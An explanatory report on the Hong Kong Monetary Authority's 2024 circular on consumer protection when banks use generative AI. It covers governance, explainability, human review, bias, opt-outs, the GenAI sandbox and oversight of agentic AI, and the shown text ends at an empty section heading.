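# The Hong Kong Monetary Authority's August 2024 circular on consumer protection and generative AI

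## What is the circular, and why did the HKMA issue it?

On 19 August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's de facto central bank and its banking supervisor, sent a circular to the chief executives of all the banks it supervises. A circular is a letter in which the HKMA tells the institutions it supervises what it expects of them. *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers how banks should protect consumers when they use generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio, video or code, in customer-facing applications such as chatbots, targeted marketing and robo-advisers (software that gives investment or insurance advice). It has four pages and two annexes. Alan Au, the HKMA's Executive Director (Banking Conduct), signed it, and copies went to the two industry associations and the government's Secretary for Financial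 Services and the Treasury.

The HKMA was established on 1 April 1993, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Assessment of Basel large exposures regulations* (2020). It runs monetary policy, manages the official reserves and supervises "authorized institutions", the legal term for banks and other companies permitted to take deposits. The circular covers all three tiers of these institutions, which at the end of January 2024 comprised 151 licensed banks, 16 restricted licence banks and 12 deposit-taking companies (Chan, Poon and Yeung, 2024, in *Banking Regulation*).

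The circular does not cover brokers and insurers that are not authorized institutions, and some of them were ahead of the banks in using generative AI. Tiger Brokers, for example, already had a chatbot that offered stock advice, according to Shen's South China Morning Post report, *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias*.

### The 2019 principles

The circular extends the principles in the HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Big Data Analytics*, dated 5 November 2019 and also signed by Au. According to the HKMA, banks said at a roundtable it held to collect the industry's views on supervision that they would welcome guidance on protecting consumers when using "BDAI", the HKMA's umbrella term for big data analytics and artificial intelligence. The HKMA drew on that feedback and on a paper about financial consumer protection in the digital age from the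 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

The 2019 principles cover four areas. Under governance and accountability, a bank's board and senior management answer for every decision that BDAI drives. Fairness means treating customers objectively and consistently, which includes complying with discrimination law and not refusing basic banking services without justification. Transparency and disclosure covers what banks tell customers about the technology and the use of their data, and how customers can ask for a review of a decision. Under data privacy and protection, banks should comply with Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance and follow good practice, such as collecting as little data as possible and keeping it as briefly as possible. Banks apply all four principles in proportion to the risk of each BDAI application.

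These principles are easy to confuse with the HKMA's *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), issued four days earlier, on 1 November. That document came from the banking supervision department and deals with risk management. Its 12 principles cover developers' competence, data quality, model validation, audit logs, outside vendors, cybersecurity and contingency plans. Both sets make the board accountable, rule out a "black-box excuse", and require banks to tell customers beforehand that a service runs on AI. But the HKMA wrote the 1 November principles mainly with banks' own risks in mind, and announced in the same letter that separate guidance on consumer protection would follow.

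Both sets bear on generative AI. In a footnote to the 2024 circular the HKMA refers banks to the 1 November principles for risk management and promises to update them from time to time. (Its guidance has kept growing: the ART framework for bank AI, named for accountability, resilience and trust, is the subject of Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026).)

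### The case for adding to them

In 2024, the HKMA classed generative AI as a form of BDAI that creates new content based on vast amounts of data. It reasoned that because the risks are broadly similar to those of other BDAI, the 2019 principles already apply, again in proportion to risk. A bank would presumably need to take less care with a chatbot that gives branch opening hours than with one that explains mortgage terms.

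The HKMA argues that the old principles alone are not enough, because generative AI relies on complex models and two of its weaknesses could have an "even more significant impact on customers". One is poor explainability, where a bank cannot properly explain how a model reached its output. The other is hallucination, which the HKMA defines as output that seems realistic but is factually incorrect, incomplete, missing important information or irrelevant to the context.

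That definition is wider than the everyday one, which covers only what a model makes up. If a chatbot describes a loan accurately but leaves out the charge for early repayment, its answer is a hallucination in the HKMA's sense, even though every sentence is true. The wider definition is sensible for a consumer protection document, since a customer can lose as much money from an omission as from a made-up claim.

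So the HKMA added principles under each of the four areas, including human control over the model's output early in deployment, a chance for customers to opt out, and disclosure of the model's limitations.

### What banks were doing in May 2024

The HKMA wrote that banks had shown growing interest in generative AI "in recent months", but that few had used it in customer-facing services. The evidence is in Annex 2, the HKMA's *Survey on Consumer Protection in respect of the Use of Big Data*. In May 2024, the HKMA surveyed 28 authorized institutions that mainly serve retail customers.

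Of the 28 institutions, 21 (75%) were using BDAI or planning to. The most common uses were operational automation and document processing (20), detecting fraud and money laundering (19) and identity checks (18). Sales and marketing (13), customer chatbots (12) and credit assessment (8) were less common.

For generative AI the share was 39%, or 11 institutions. The HKMA counted users and planners together, so the number with a working system was 11 at most. Their reported uses were:

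| Use of generative AI | Use cases reported, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Summarisation and translation | 10 |
| Coding | 4 |
| Drafting customer responses | 2 |
| Sales and marketing materials | 2 |
| Internal chatbots | 2 |

Only four of these 20 use cases relate to customers, and in those the model helped to prepare replies or marketing materials. The 12 customer chatbots appear only in the wider BDAI count, which suggests that they ran on older techniques. The HKMA was therefore writing mostly for applications that the surveyed banks did not yet have. It is reasonable to write principles before banks have spent money on systems that would breach them, but this timing also meant that the HKMA could draw on little experience of Hong Kong customers dealing with generative AI.

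Most of the generative AI products were ready-made by outside suppliers. A bank's board may thus have to answer for a model whose inner workings the bank's own staff know little about. Neither of the two consumer protection circulars has a clause on suppliers, but under the 1 November 2019 principles a bank investigates suppliers before relying on them and reviews their services periodically.

The HKMA also used the survey to argue that the 2019 principles had worked. It wrote that the spread of BDAI showed they had benefited banks and customers, and that they had raised customers' confidence. The survey is weak evidence for this, because the HKMA asked institutions what they used, and the published summary has no earlier year for comparison and no data from customers. Banks might well have adopted the same tools without the principles.

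### Legal force

Accounts differ on whether the circular is binding. Shen placed it among the "non-binding guidelines" that Hong Kong's regulators were using to respond to generative AI in the absence of a law on it. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *HKMA Enhanced Consumer Protection in the Use of GenAI by Authorized Institutions* (2024) that the HKMA "has imposed" additional principles. Shen's description is legally correct, but Mayer Brown's is closer to how a supervised bank has to treat the circular.

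The Banking Ordinance, Hong Kong's bank supervision law, lets the Monetary Authority (the official who heads the HKMA) make binding rules on disclosure, exposure limits, capital and liquidity. The Monetary Authority can also publish statutory guidelines in the government Gazette. Below these is non-statutory guidance, which the HKMA's *The Legal and Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes as recommendations on standards that institutions should aim to achieve. The 2024 circular appears to be non-statutory guidance, since it cites no section of the Banking Ordinance as its basis and contains no penalty.

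A bank would still be unwise to ignore the circular. The HKMA acknowledges in its standing collection of guidance, the *Supervisory Policy Manual* (2024), that even statutory guidelines do not themselves have the force of law. But it warns that failing to follow any guideline, statutory or not, may call into question whether a bank still meets the minimum criteria for authorization, which the HKMA continues to apply after a bank is licensed.

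Strictly speaking, the warning concerns the manual's own modules, and a free-standing circular is not one of them. But the circular is linked more directly to the licence through one of the criteria, which requires a bank to conduct its business with integrity, prudence and competence. In its guide to the criteria, the HKMA (2026) says that breaches of recognised codes of conduct may raise doubts about whether a bank meets this requirement, and it names the Code of Banking Practice and the Treat Customers Fairly Charter. The 2019 principles require banks to honour both documents whenever they use BDAI, and the 2024 circular extends those principles to generative AI. The Code is voluntary and has no statutory force, as Conventus Law points out, but the HKMA monitors compliance with it. When the HKMA responds to a breach, it considers how serious the breach was, whether the bank acted deliberately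 and whether depositors could suffer.

The consequences would usually start small. HKMA examiners normally visit the major local institutions at least once a year and overseas ones every four to five years. They report weaknesses, recommend remedies and follow up on them. The HKMA can also demand an auditor's report on a bank's controls. It considers a bank's risk management when setting the bank's supervisory rating and, for locally incorporated institutions, minimum capital, so poor controls can cost a bank money. In more serious cases, it can restrict a bank's business by attaching conditions to its authorization or, at the extreme, revoke the authorization. A missing chatbot notice seems very unlikely to lead to revocation, but repeated harm to customers after warnings might.

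In 2019 the HKMA issued a circular encouraging banks to adopt an ethical framework for data use that Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner had expressly labelled non-binding. Cassidy, Birch and colleagues, writing for the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, wrote that the circular "arguably elevates the legal status" of the framework for banks, because the HKMA was likely to build it into supervision and inspection. The HKMA did much the same in 2024, when it said banks should pay due regard to two of the Commissioner's papers on AI, from August 2021 and June 2024.

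Raymond Chan King-wang, the HKMA's executive director for enforcement and anti-money laundering, told the Asian Financial Forum in 2026 that the HKMA would never accept from banks the excuse that a machine had caused a failure of internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

Customers are in a weaker position than the supervisor. The HKMA addressed the circular to chief executives, and nothing in it gives a customer a right to compensation or a right to sue. Since it lacks the force of law, a customer could probably not bring a claim on the circular alone. (The Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance, which it tells banks to obey, binds them anyway.)

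A customer can cite the circular in a complaint as evidence of how the supervisor thinks a bank should behave. If the complaint is about money and the bank does not settle it, the customer can turn to the Financial Dispute Resolution Centre, which offers mediation and arbitration. Every bank must belong to the Centre's scheme as a condition of its authorization. It is unclear how much weight a mediator or arbitrator would give to a breach of the circular. The Centre passes information about systemic issues and suspected serious misconduct to the HKMA, so a run of complaints about the same chatbot could lead the HKMA to get involved even if no single customer has a strong case.

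### Using AI to protect customers

Generative AI lets banks design and promote products for individual customers. The HKMA reasons that banks could use the same precision to protect consumers, and Au closed the letter by encouraging them to explore three uses: identifying vulnerable customers who need more protection and education; identifying customers who may need more information or clarification to understand a product's features, risks and terms; and sending fraud alerts to customers who are making riskier transactions.

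The fraud alerts were the least novel of these, since banks had already reported 19 use cases in fraud and money-laundering detection in May. The other two would take more work, and they carry a risk that the HKMA does not mention in this passage. A bank could use a model that identifies customers who struggle with the small print to target those customers for sales. The general fairness principle would count against such a use, but the HKMA attached no specific safeguard to its suggestion. It also only "encouraged" banks to try the three uses, which is the weakest verb in the circular, so a bank that tries none of them is not in breach.

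## What must a bank do before and after it puts generative AI in front of customers?

A bank must do most of the work before launch. It must take the project through a committee, define what the tool is for, write policies, test the model and tell customers they will be dealing with AI. Once the tool is live, the bank must keep a person in control of the output, let customers opt out, handle requests for review and continue to check the model. Many of these duties date from 2019, and the HKMA reprinted the older ones as Annex 1 to the 2024 circular.

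| Area | Since 2019, for all BDAI | Added in 2024, for customer-facing generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Documented framework; explainable models that the bank understands; validation before launch and reviews afterwards | Committee review of the effect on customers; defined scope; policies on responsible use; human-in-the-loop early on |
| Fairness | Compliance with discrimination law; access to basic banking; allowance for customers' finances and digital literacy; possible manual intervention in lending | No unfair bias in outputs, with suggested methods; opt-out early on |
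| Transparency | Notice before the service starts; reviews and explanations on request; fair complaint handling; customer education | Disclosure of the model's purpose and limitations |
| Data | Compliance with privacy law; minimal collection; clear consent | Due regard to the Privacy Commissioner's 2021 and 2024 papers on AI |

The HKMA put "among others" before most of these lists, so a bank that does everything on them may still not have done enough.

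### Governance

In 2024 the HKMA added that the board and senior management should have "thoroughly considered" the possible effect on customers "through an appropriate committee". It left the choice of committee to the bank. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) is more specific in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its framework for organisations that buy AI. It recommends a committee that reports to the board, with a senior executive in the lead and members from the business side, data science, cybersecurity, legal, compliance, audit and customer service.

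Defining a tool's scope matters more for generative AI than it did for older chatbots. A chatbot that matches questions to a fixed list of answers cannot stray from the list, but a large language model will respond to almost any request, so one launched to answer mortgage questions may also give tax advice. The HKMA wants banks to define the scope so that nobody uses the tool in unintended areas, which probably requires technical blocks as well as a written policy.

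Validation was already a duty in 2019. It covers the reliability, fairness, accuracy and relevance of the model, the data and the results, and in its 1 November principles the HKMA preferred that an independent party take part. A language model is harder to validate than a credit score because it can answer the same question differently depending on the phrasing, or even when the phrasing stays the same. The PCPD suggests testing with unusual cases and malicious inputs, and checking whether results repeat. (The HKMA (2025) has since published guidance on evaluating outputs, based on trials with banks.)

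Neither consumer protection circular sets a minimum accuracy rate. If customers ask a chatbot 10,000 questions about fees a month and it gets 99% of them right, it gives 100 wrong answers a month. The board must decide whether that is acceptable, and it should at least know the number before launch.

The 1 November principles also apply when testing misses a problem. Banks should keep audit logs so that they can investigate incidents, and they should be able to suspend an AI application promptly and fall back on staff or a conventional process.

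### Explainability

Under the 2019 duty, a bank should ensure an "appropriate level of explainability" with "no black-box excuse" and be able to understand its models. The 2024 circular added no new test, so the 2019 wording still applies, although the HKMA wrote it before banks were buying large language models.

Such a model produces text piece by piece using billions of numerical weights, and nobody, including the vendor, can fully trace why it produced one answer rather than another. The model's own explanation is also generated text and may not match how it produced the answer. The HKMA can hardly have used "understood" to mean understanding a model's inner workings, because no bank could meet that standard, and in 2024 the HKMA wrote principles for using these models.

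A more workable reading starts from the word "appropriate". The 1 November principles tie the level of explainability to how material the application is. For a chatbot that answers questions, a bank could reasonably be expected to know what the model is for, which documents and instructions it uses, how often it fails and on which topics. The bank should also be able to reconstruct any individual conversation. Where the system retrieves documents before it replies, the PCPD suggests letting staff trace the source of an answer. If the chatbot misstates a fee, the trace shows which fee schedule the model was given, but not why the answer was wrong.

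Decisions about a customer require more explanation. The PCPD recommends explaining, where feasible, the major factors behind both the system's outputs in general and each individual output. It adds that explainability may matter more than accuracy when a decision affects a customer's access to services and an employee has to explain it. For credit decisions, it is probably safest to have a simpler scoring model decide and use the language model only to communicate the results.

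The two regulators do not quite agree on what a bank should do when it has no explanation. The PCPD asks organisations to say so explicitly. A bank that told a customer "we cannot explain this" would follow that advice, but it would also come close to the black-box excuse that the HKMA rules out.

Buying from a vendor makes all of this harder, since the vendor may refuse to disclose how it trained or tested the model. The PCPD recommends asking suppliers for information and explanations about outputs. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Issues Guidance on Gen-AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024) advises banks to build their own expertise in whatever model they adopt. Both are sensible, but a bank has the most leverage before it signs the contract, and it should look for another vendor if it cannot get basic test results by then.

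As of October 2025, the HKMA was still developing a toolkit for explainable AI through Project Noor, a joint effort with the Bank for International Settlements Innovation Hub (HKMA, 2025). It also plans guidance on managing outside suppliers, according to its *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond*.

### Human-in-the-loop

Under the human-in-the-loop approach, a person keeps control of the decision-making process. The HKMA listed this as one example of a control in its principles of 1 November 2019. In the 2024 circular, it said banks should use the approach early in the deployment of any customer-facing generative AI, to ensure that outputs are "accurate and not misleading".

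Human-in-the-loop review is easy to picture when a model drafts an email and an employee corrects and sends it. A live chatbot replies within seconds, and if an employee has to approve each reply, it becomes a drafting tool for staff. Checking only a sample of conversations afterwards does not seem to meet the requirement, because in 2019 the HKMA listed "human-in-the-loop mechanism" and "sample quality assurance check" as separate examples of controls. On a strict reading, then, a bank should not let a generative chatbot answer customers unsupervised in the early stage.

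The PCPD suggests a looser arrangement, "human-in-command", where keeping a person in the loop is impracticable or not cost-effective. Under this arrangement, people oversee the system and intervene when necessary. The HKMA did not offer this alternative, but it told banks to apply its principles in proportion to risk. A bank could argue that human-in-command is enough for low-risk questions, but it could hardly argue the same for questions about loan charges.

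The quality of a human check also depends on the person doing it. The PCPD warns of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. An employee who has approved 200 correct replies in a row may well skim the next one. The PCPD therefore wants reviewers to have training and the authority to overrule the system. They also need time and the right documents to check details such as fees, which can be wrong even in a fluent reply.

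### Fairness and bias

In 2024, the HKMA added that outputs should not lead to unfair bias or disadvantage for any customer or group. It suggested three methods for banks to consider, but each leaves something out.

Anonymising certain categories of data stops a model from using, say, a customer's sex or ethnicity directly, but the model can still use proxies for these, such as a home district or first name. With a chatbot, the customer's writing may be a proxy too. Removing the data can also make bias harder to find, because a bank that does not know which groups its customers belong to cannot compare how it treats those groups.

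Using datasets that fairly represent the population helps when a group would otherwise be missing or scarce. The PCPD mentions duplicating records from a small group or deleting some from a large one to even out the numbers. But a bank that buys a finished model has little control over what the vendor trained it on. Lending records also don't show whether applicants the bank turned down would have repaid, and rebalancing can't supply that information.

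The last method is adjusting the model to remove bias during validation and review, for instance with a person in the loop. The bank needs a definition of fairness to do this, and the PCPD notes that some mathematical definitions are incompatible. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 out of 100 in another. A perfectly accurate model approves 80 people in the first group and 50 in the second. Everyone who would repay gets a loan, which satisfies the definition called equality of opportunity, but the approval rates differ, which violates demographic parity. If the bank evens out the rates by approving the 65 best applicants in each group, it rejects 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lends to 15 in the second who will not. The HKMA did not say which definition banks should use, so each bank has to choose one and be ready to defend it.

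These definitions fit yes-or-no decisions. A chatbot that only gives information has no approval rate, so a bank would have to test it for bias in another way, such as by checking whether its answers are as accurate in Chinese as in English.

### The opt-out

The HKMA set out the opt-out as a main rule with two alternatives:

1. During the early stage, customers can opt out of generative AI and request human intervention in a decision it has generated, at their discretion and "as far as practicable".
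2. Where a bank cannot offer an opt-out "for some reasons", it provides a channel through which customers can request a review of the decision.
3. As technology develops, other measures with the same effect as an opt-out are also acceptable.

The second option gives customers much less than the first, which lets them opt out before anything has gone wrong rather than ask for a review afterwards. The HKMA also wrote of "human intervention" in the first case but only of "review" in the second, so it is unclear whether a person must carry out the review. The 2019 principles already required a review, so a bank that takes the second option does little more than it already had to.

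What counts as a good enough reason therefore matters a lot, but the HKMA gave no examples, and its phrase "for some reasons" is very vague. Cost might qualify, or a lack of staff at night. A bank that already runs a call centre would struggle to argue that it cannot connect a chatbot user to a person during office hours.

The HKMA gave no example of the third option either. A button that transfers the customer to an employee at any point in the conversation would presumably qualify.

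### When does the "early stage" end?

Both the human-in-the-loop approach and the opt-out apply "during the early stage of deploying customer-facing GenAI applications". The HKMA did not define the early stage or say who decides when it ends.

In the two clauses, "early stage" more naturally refers to each bank's own deployment. On that reading, a bank that launched a chatbot in September 2024 could have decided by the end of that year that its early stage was over. It could also have treated its second chatbot as a continuation of the first. But elsewhere in the same letter, the HKMA applied the phrase to the whole sector, writing that banks' adoption of generative AI was "still at an early stage". If the clauses also refer to the sector, the safeguards can last for years. The HKMA's *Keynote Speech at “Risk & Compliance Re-imagined” Seminar* (2025), given 14 months after the circular, described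 banks' adoption as "still in its early stages", although 75% of surveyed financial institutions had at least one use case or were piloting new ones.

In practice the bank decides when to end the human check, and the HKMA can challenge that decision when it examines the bank. The bank has an incentive to end the check early, since reviewers cost money. It would be better to base the decision on evidence. A bank could set a maximum error rate for each topic before launch and keep the human check until enough reviewed replies show that the chatbot meets it. Even if reviewers find no errors in 300 randomly chosen replies, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The count should also start again when the vendor replaces the underlying model. The PCPD recommends a new risk assessment after any significant change to how a system works.

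The PCPD avoids the problem by tying human oversight to risk instead of time. A person stays in the loop for a high-risk use, such as assessing creditworthiness for automated financial decisions, for as long as it remains high-risk. The HKMA has continued to emphasize human oversight as banks have gained experience. Its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, listed effective human oversight among the things banks need to get the full benefit of AI when he presented the ART framework in October 2026, according to 卢 (2026), in *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*.

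The board is always accountable, the bank must continue its reviews, and customers can always ask for a review of a decision. When the early stage ends, customers lose the option of avoiding the model and the assurance that a person is checking its answers.

### Disclosure and data

Since 2019, banks have had to tell customers in advance about their use of AI and its risks. The 2024 circular requires them to also explain why they adopted the model and what its limitations are. The PCPD would let an organisation skip the notice where the use of AI is obvious from the context, but the HKMA makes no such exception.

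Most chatbots already warn that they can make mistakes, but this warning is not very useful because it applies equally to every answer. A notice that the chatbot may misquote fees, with a link to the official list, would better serve the HKMA's stated aim of improving customers' understanding of the outputs. A bank that gives a warning still has a duty to ensure that outputs are accurate.

The PCPD's 2021 guidance mainly addresses organisations that develop AI themselves, so the 2024 framework is more useful to a bank that buys a chatbot. Two rules of the Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance matter most. A bank cannot use personal data for a new and unrelated purpose without the customer's express and voluntary consent, which may stop it from training a model on old conversations unless it anonymises them first. If a vendor processes the data for the bank, the bank must ensure, by contract or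 otherwise, that the vendor keeps the data secure and does not hold it longer than necessary.

### A hypothetical example

In 2019 the HKMA invited the industry to develop worked examples of its principles, but it put none in either circular. The following example is hypothetical. A bank has just launched a chatbot that it bought from a vendor. A customer asks what it would cost to repay HK$2 million of her mortgage early. The bank's terms set the fee at 2%, or HK$40,000, but the chatbot quotes 1%, or HK$20,000, and she repays. In the same conversation she asks for a higher credit card limit. The bank's scoring model, which is not generative, rejects the request, and the chatbot relays the refusal.

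A chatbot that quotes the wrong fee misinforms the customer. The bank's committee should have expected questions about fees, and the bank could have excluded them from the chatbot's scope or made it quote from the official schedule. The bank should also have tested the question in many phrasings before launch. Because the bank is at an early stage of using generative AI, an employee should have been able to stop the answer. If the bank kept proper logs, it can find out whether the chatbot used an outdated schedule or misread the current one. It would be a fairness problem if customers writing in Chinese got wrong fees more often than others, but one wrong answer is not evidence of bias.

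Her own options are weaker. She could have opted out and asked a person, but the answer looked fine, so she had no reason to. The review channel does not help her because it covers decisions, and nobody has made one about her. The bank must still handle her complaint accessibly and fairly under the 2019 circular, but neither circular obliges it to honour the lower fee. The bank may point to her loan documents, particularly since the industry's Code of Banking Practice was revised in 2023 to give borrowers fuller information on repayment obligations in Key Facts Statements (Hong Kong Government, 2023). She can reply that the bank provided the chatbot so that customers would not have to search those documents.

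The refusal is a decision, and she knows about it at once. She can ask for a review, and for an explanation of what types of data the bank used and which factors counted. The explanation has to come from the scoring model. If the chatbot makes up a plausible reason, such as a low income, the bank has a second case of misinformation to deal with. The bank should also have told her beforehand that it uses BDAI to assess credit. It should test the scoring model for bias separately from the chatbot.

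The 2024 opt-out helps her less than it seems to, because it covers decisions that generative AI has generated, and here the AI only delivered the message. If she opts out of the chatbot and calls the bank, an employee may read her the same refusal from the same scoring model. The 2019 clause on manual intervention in lending may not help either, since it is meant to prevent "irresponsible lending decisions", which more naturally means lending too much than lending too little. Privacy law may help her more. Under the Ordinance, she can request a copy of her personal data and, if the bank has her income wrong, have it corrected and apply again.

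## How was the circular received, and what has the HKMA added since?

Law firms and the press summarised the circular when it came out, and there seems to have been little public criticism. Just before the circular, the HKMA had launched a sandbox in which banks test generative AI. It has since published a report on the first tests, a framework for AI in banks and a discussion paper on agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. The circular is harder to apply to agentic AI because people cannot check every step of a long task as easily as a single chatbot reply.

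### Reactions in 2024

Mayer Brown published a briefing eight days after the circular, summarising the principles without adding advice for banks. The firm also notes that the PCPD's 2024 framework outlines how the PCPD would investigate a data breach linked to AI, which gives banks a practical reason to read the framework besides the HKMA's request to pay it due regard.

On 19 September 2024, Gibson Dunn advised banks to update their policies on generative AI and to have the board, senior management and a governance committee consider customer-facing uses thoroughly. Most of this advice restates the circular. The firm also suggested teaching staff about the features and risks of AI so that staff escalate problems properly. This is sensible, since a call-centre employee may well be the first to hear that a chatbot is quoting the wrong fee.

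The same briefing covers an HKMA circular of 9 September 2024 on using AI to detect money laundering. Banks with significant operations in Hong Kong had to study whether this was feasible, get the study signed off at board level and send it to the HKMA with an implementation plan by the end of March 2025. The consumer protection circular set no comparable task, so banks had no deadline for showing the HKMA what they had done.

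Public evidence of compliance is scarce too. Anyone can see whether a bank's chatbot has a notice or an opt-out button, but banks keep their committee papers and test results internal.

Neither law firm's briefing, written for clients, reports what banks thought of the circular. Shen's article and Global Finance's *Hong Kong Bank Regulator Updates GenAI Guidelines* also quote no bank, industry association or consumer body on it. Both articles feature the opt-out prominently but omit that it applies only early in deployment and "as far as practicable", so their readers could easily have expected a stronger right than the HKMA had given.

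### Testing in the sandbox

The HKMA and Cyberport, a government-funded technology hub, launched the GenA.I. Sandbox on 13 August 2024, six days before the circular. It gives banks a controlled environment to develop and test AI systems. Under the HKMA's *Arrangement for Generative A.I. Sandbox* (2024), participants get early supervisory feedback from the HKMA, which uses what it learns to write guidance for the rest of the industry. Customer experience is one of the three intended areas of use, alongside risk management and fraud prevention.

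In the circular, the HKMA tells banks to validate their models but gives little detail on how to do it, which the sandbox helps with.

The first group of banks ran trials from early 2025 until 31 October 2025, when the HKMA published a report of practical lessons. According to the HKMA's covering letter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (2025), the report gives guidance on preparing data, fine-tuning models, evaluating outputs, and monitoring and optimising the system.

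All of these affect how often a customer gets a wrong answer. If a bank leaves last year's fee schedule among a chatbot's documents, the chatbot may quote it accurately and still give the wrong fee. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a ready-made model on selected examples, can help a chatbot use the bank's vocabulary but doesn't guarantee correct figures. The bank therefore has to check outputs against known correct answers, and keep doing so after launch as its products and its customers' questions change. The HKMA "encouraged" banks to review the report, which is meant to help them meet the circular and doesn't add a duty.

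For the second group, the HKMA (2025) selected 27 use cases involving 20 banks and 14 technology partners from more than 60 proposals. Trials began in early 2026, according to the Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation second cohort of Gen AI Sandbox*. Some participants used AI to check the quality of other AI output. Others simulated attacks to test their defences against digital fraud.

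Automated checks could greatly reduce the amount of human review needed. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, of which 100 are wrong, and a second model catches 90 of the wrong ones but also flags 2% of the correct ones. Staff then have 288 replies to review instead of 10,000, and 10 wrong replies get through. But two models with similar training may make the same mistakes, in which case the second will miss the first one's errors. A bank would have to use human reviewers to measure how often this happens before relying on the checks. Even then, automated checking alone would not satisfy the circular's early-stage clause, under which a person keeps control.

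HSBC tested two uses that directly affect customers. One turns text into sign language to help customers with hearing loss get information and use banking services. The other detects deepfake photographs and altered documents when the bank verifies a customer, 卢 reports. Kazimierz Kelles-Krauz, who heads digital channels and AI for HSBC's retail and wealth business in Hong Kong, said the sandbox let the bank test, understand and improve such tools before considering wider use, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報) report *滙豐香港成功試驗兩項針對客戶體驗及防騙能力用例*.

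HSBC called both trials successful, but neither news report gives an error rate. Human review of the sign language translation would require fluent signers, preferably including deaf customers, because an employee who cannot sign cannot tell whether the translation is right. The risk to customers from deepfake detection is that the system rejects a genuine photograph and locks someone out of an account. A bank should measure how often that happens and whether it happens more to some groups than others.

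The *Joint Circular on the Expansion of Generative Artificial Intelligence Sandbox* (HKMA, SFC, IA and MPFA, 2026) announced that the sandbox, previously limited to banks, would also open to firms supervised by the securities, insurance and pensions regulators. *Hong Kong selects pilots for agentic AI sandbox* (Cheng, 2026) reported that the enlarged scheme had 30 financial institutions, 27 technology partners and 36 use cases by August. The Hong Kong Government expected technical trials to start later in the year. Joining the sandbox does not bring an insurer under the 2024 circular.

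### Project Noor

The first trials also led to Project Noor, the HKMA's joint project to build an explainability toolkit. Eddie Yue, the HKMA's chief executive, said insights from the sandbox guided the project's start.

In September 2026 Yue gave a timetable for what appears to be the same toolkit, although the news report (香港中通社, *香港金管局參與開發AI工具包 料明年推出*, 2026) does not name Noor. Yue expected the partners, who include Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and the Saudi Central Bank, to test a prototype in the last quarter of 2026, and hoped to release the toolkit to banks in early 2027.

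Yue said the toolkit is meant to help banks and regulators assess whether a particular use of AI is reliable. Reliability is different from explainability, because a bank can measure how often a chatbot misquotes fees without knowing why it does so. Until the toolkit arrives, each bank has to decide for itself what level of explainability is "appropriate".

### Why agents are harder to check

More than 60% of the use cases in the sandbox's second round explored agentic AI, according to 卢. Examples included automatically planning and carrying out multi-step tasks within an authorised and controlled scope.

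Suppose a customer asks her bank's AI agent to put her spare cash into a time deposit. The agent looks up her balance and upcoming payments, estimates how much she can spare, compares terms and opens the deposit. But it overlooks a tax bill due next week and locks up HK$50,000 for three months. An employee who checks only the last step sees a valid deposit at the correct rate, and would have to redo the estimate to find the mistake.

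Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only about 82% of the time. Checking every step would catch many of the errors, but at 30 seconds a step, 1,000 such tasks a day would take about 167 hours of staff time, or roughly 21 employees working eight-hour days. The bank might gain little over having those employees do the tasks themselves.

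The customer's own safeguards are also poorly suited to AI agents. The circular lets her request human intervention in a decision made by generative AI, or a review of it. In this example, the decision that hurt her was the estimate of her spare cash, which she never saw. If she opts out halfway through a task, it may be left unfinished after money has already moved.

A more practical arrangement is for a person to approve only the steps that are hard to reverse, such as opening the deposit, while the bank limits the amounts involved and logs the other steps. The approver would need to see the assumptions behind a step as well as the step itself. This arrangement is closer to the PCPD's "human-in-command" than to the strict reading of human-in-the-loop.

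### The HKMA's answer

The HKMA has been clearest about who is responsible. In 2026, Raymond Chan said it would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a problem. He was discussing internal controls and agentic AI amid growing fraud, not the circular. The Standard reports that he also said AI applications now sometimes make decisions instead of merely assisting. He urged banks to move fast, saying "standing still is definitely not an option". Banks are therefore under pressure from their supervisor to adopt agents, and are fully responsible for what those agents do.

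Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, Paul Chan, took the same position at the city's Fintech Week on 2 November 2026. He said AI agents can carry out tasks, but regulatory responsibility stays with the financial institution, according to Now財經台's *【金融科技周】陳茂波:金融機構需承擔AI代理監管責任*.

This is consistent with the circular, which makes the board accountable for every decision that generative AI drives. The board must therefore answer for an agent that locks up a customer's money, but that leaves open how much checking the bank should have done beforehand.

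The ART framework of 15 October 2026 goes some way towards that. Arthur Yuen said that it gives banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI, and that banks need clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight. "Human oversight" is broader than a person checking each output, so it could accommodate agents more easily. It is also vaguer, and 卢's account of the launch gives no specific requirements for disclosure, opt-outs or reviews at a customer's request.

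The HKMA's *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector* deals with customers more directly. It proposes that banks tell customers about the use of agents, offer human assistance and review, keep meaningful human oversight and make agents' actions traceable, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*. Of these measures, traceability would help most in the deposit example, because a good record would show which payments the agent had considered and that the tax bill was not among them. But the record would help only after the money had moved, unless someone or something checked it beforehand.

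The paper's views are preliminary, and it does not create, modify or interpret any obligations. Yue said the HKMA would use it to collect the industry's opinions, and that a new expert group from several sectors would study uses of agentic AI and how to govern them. The HKMA also launched Project SAGE, which addresses the governance and security risks of agents that conduct financial transactions (Cheng, 2026, *Know your agent*).

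### Responses to the discussion paper

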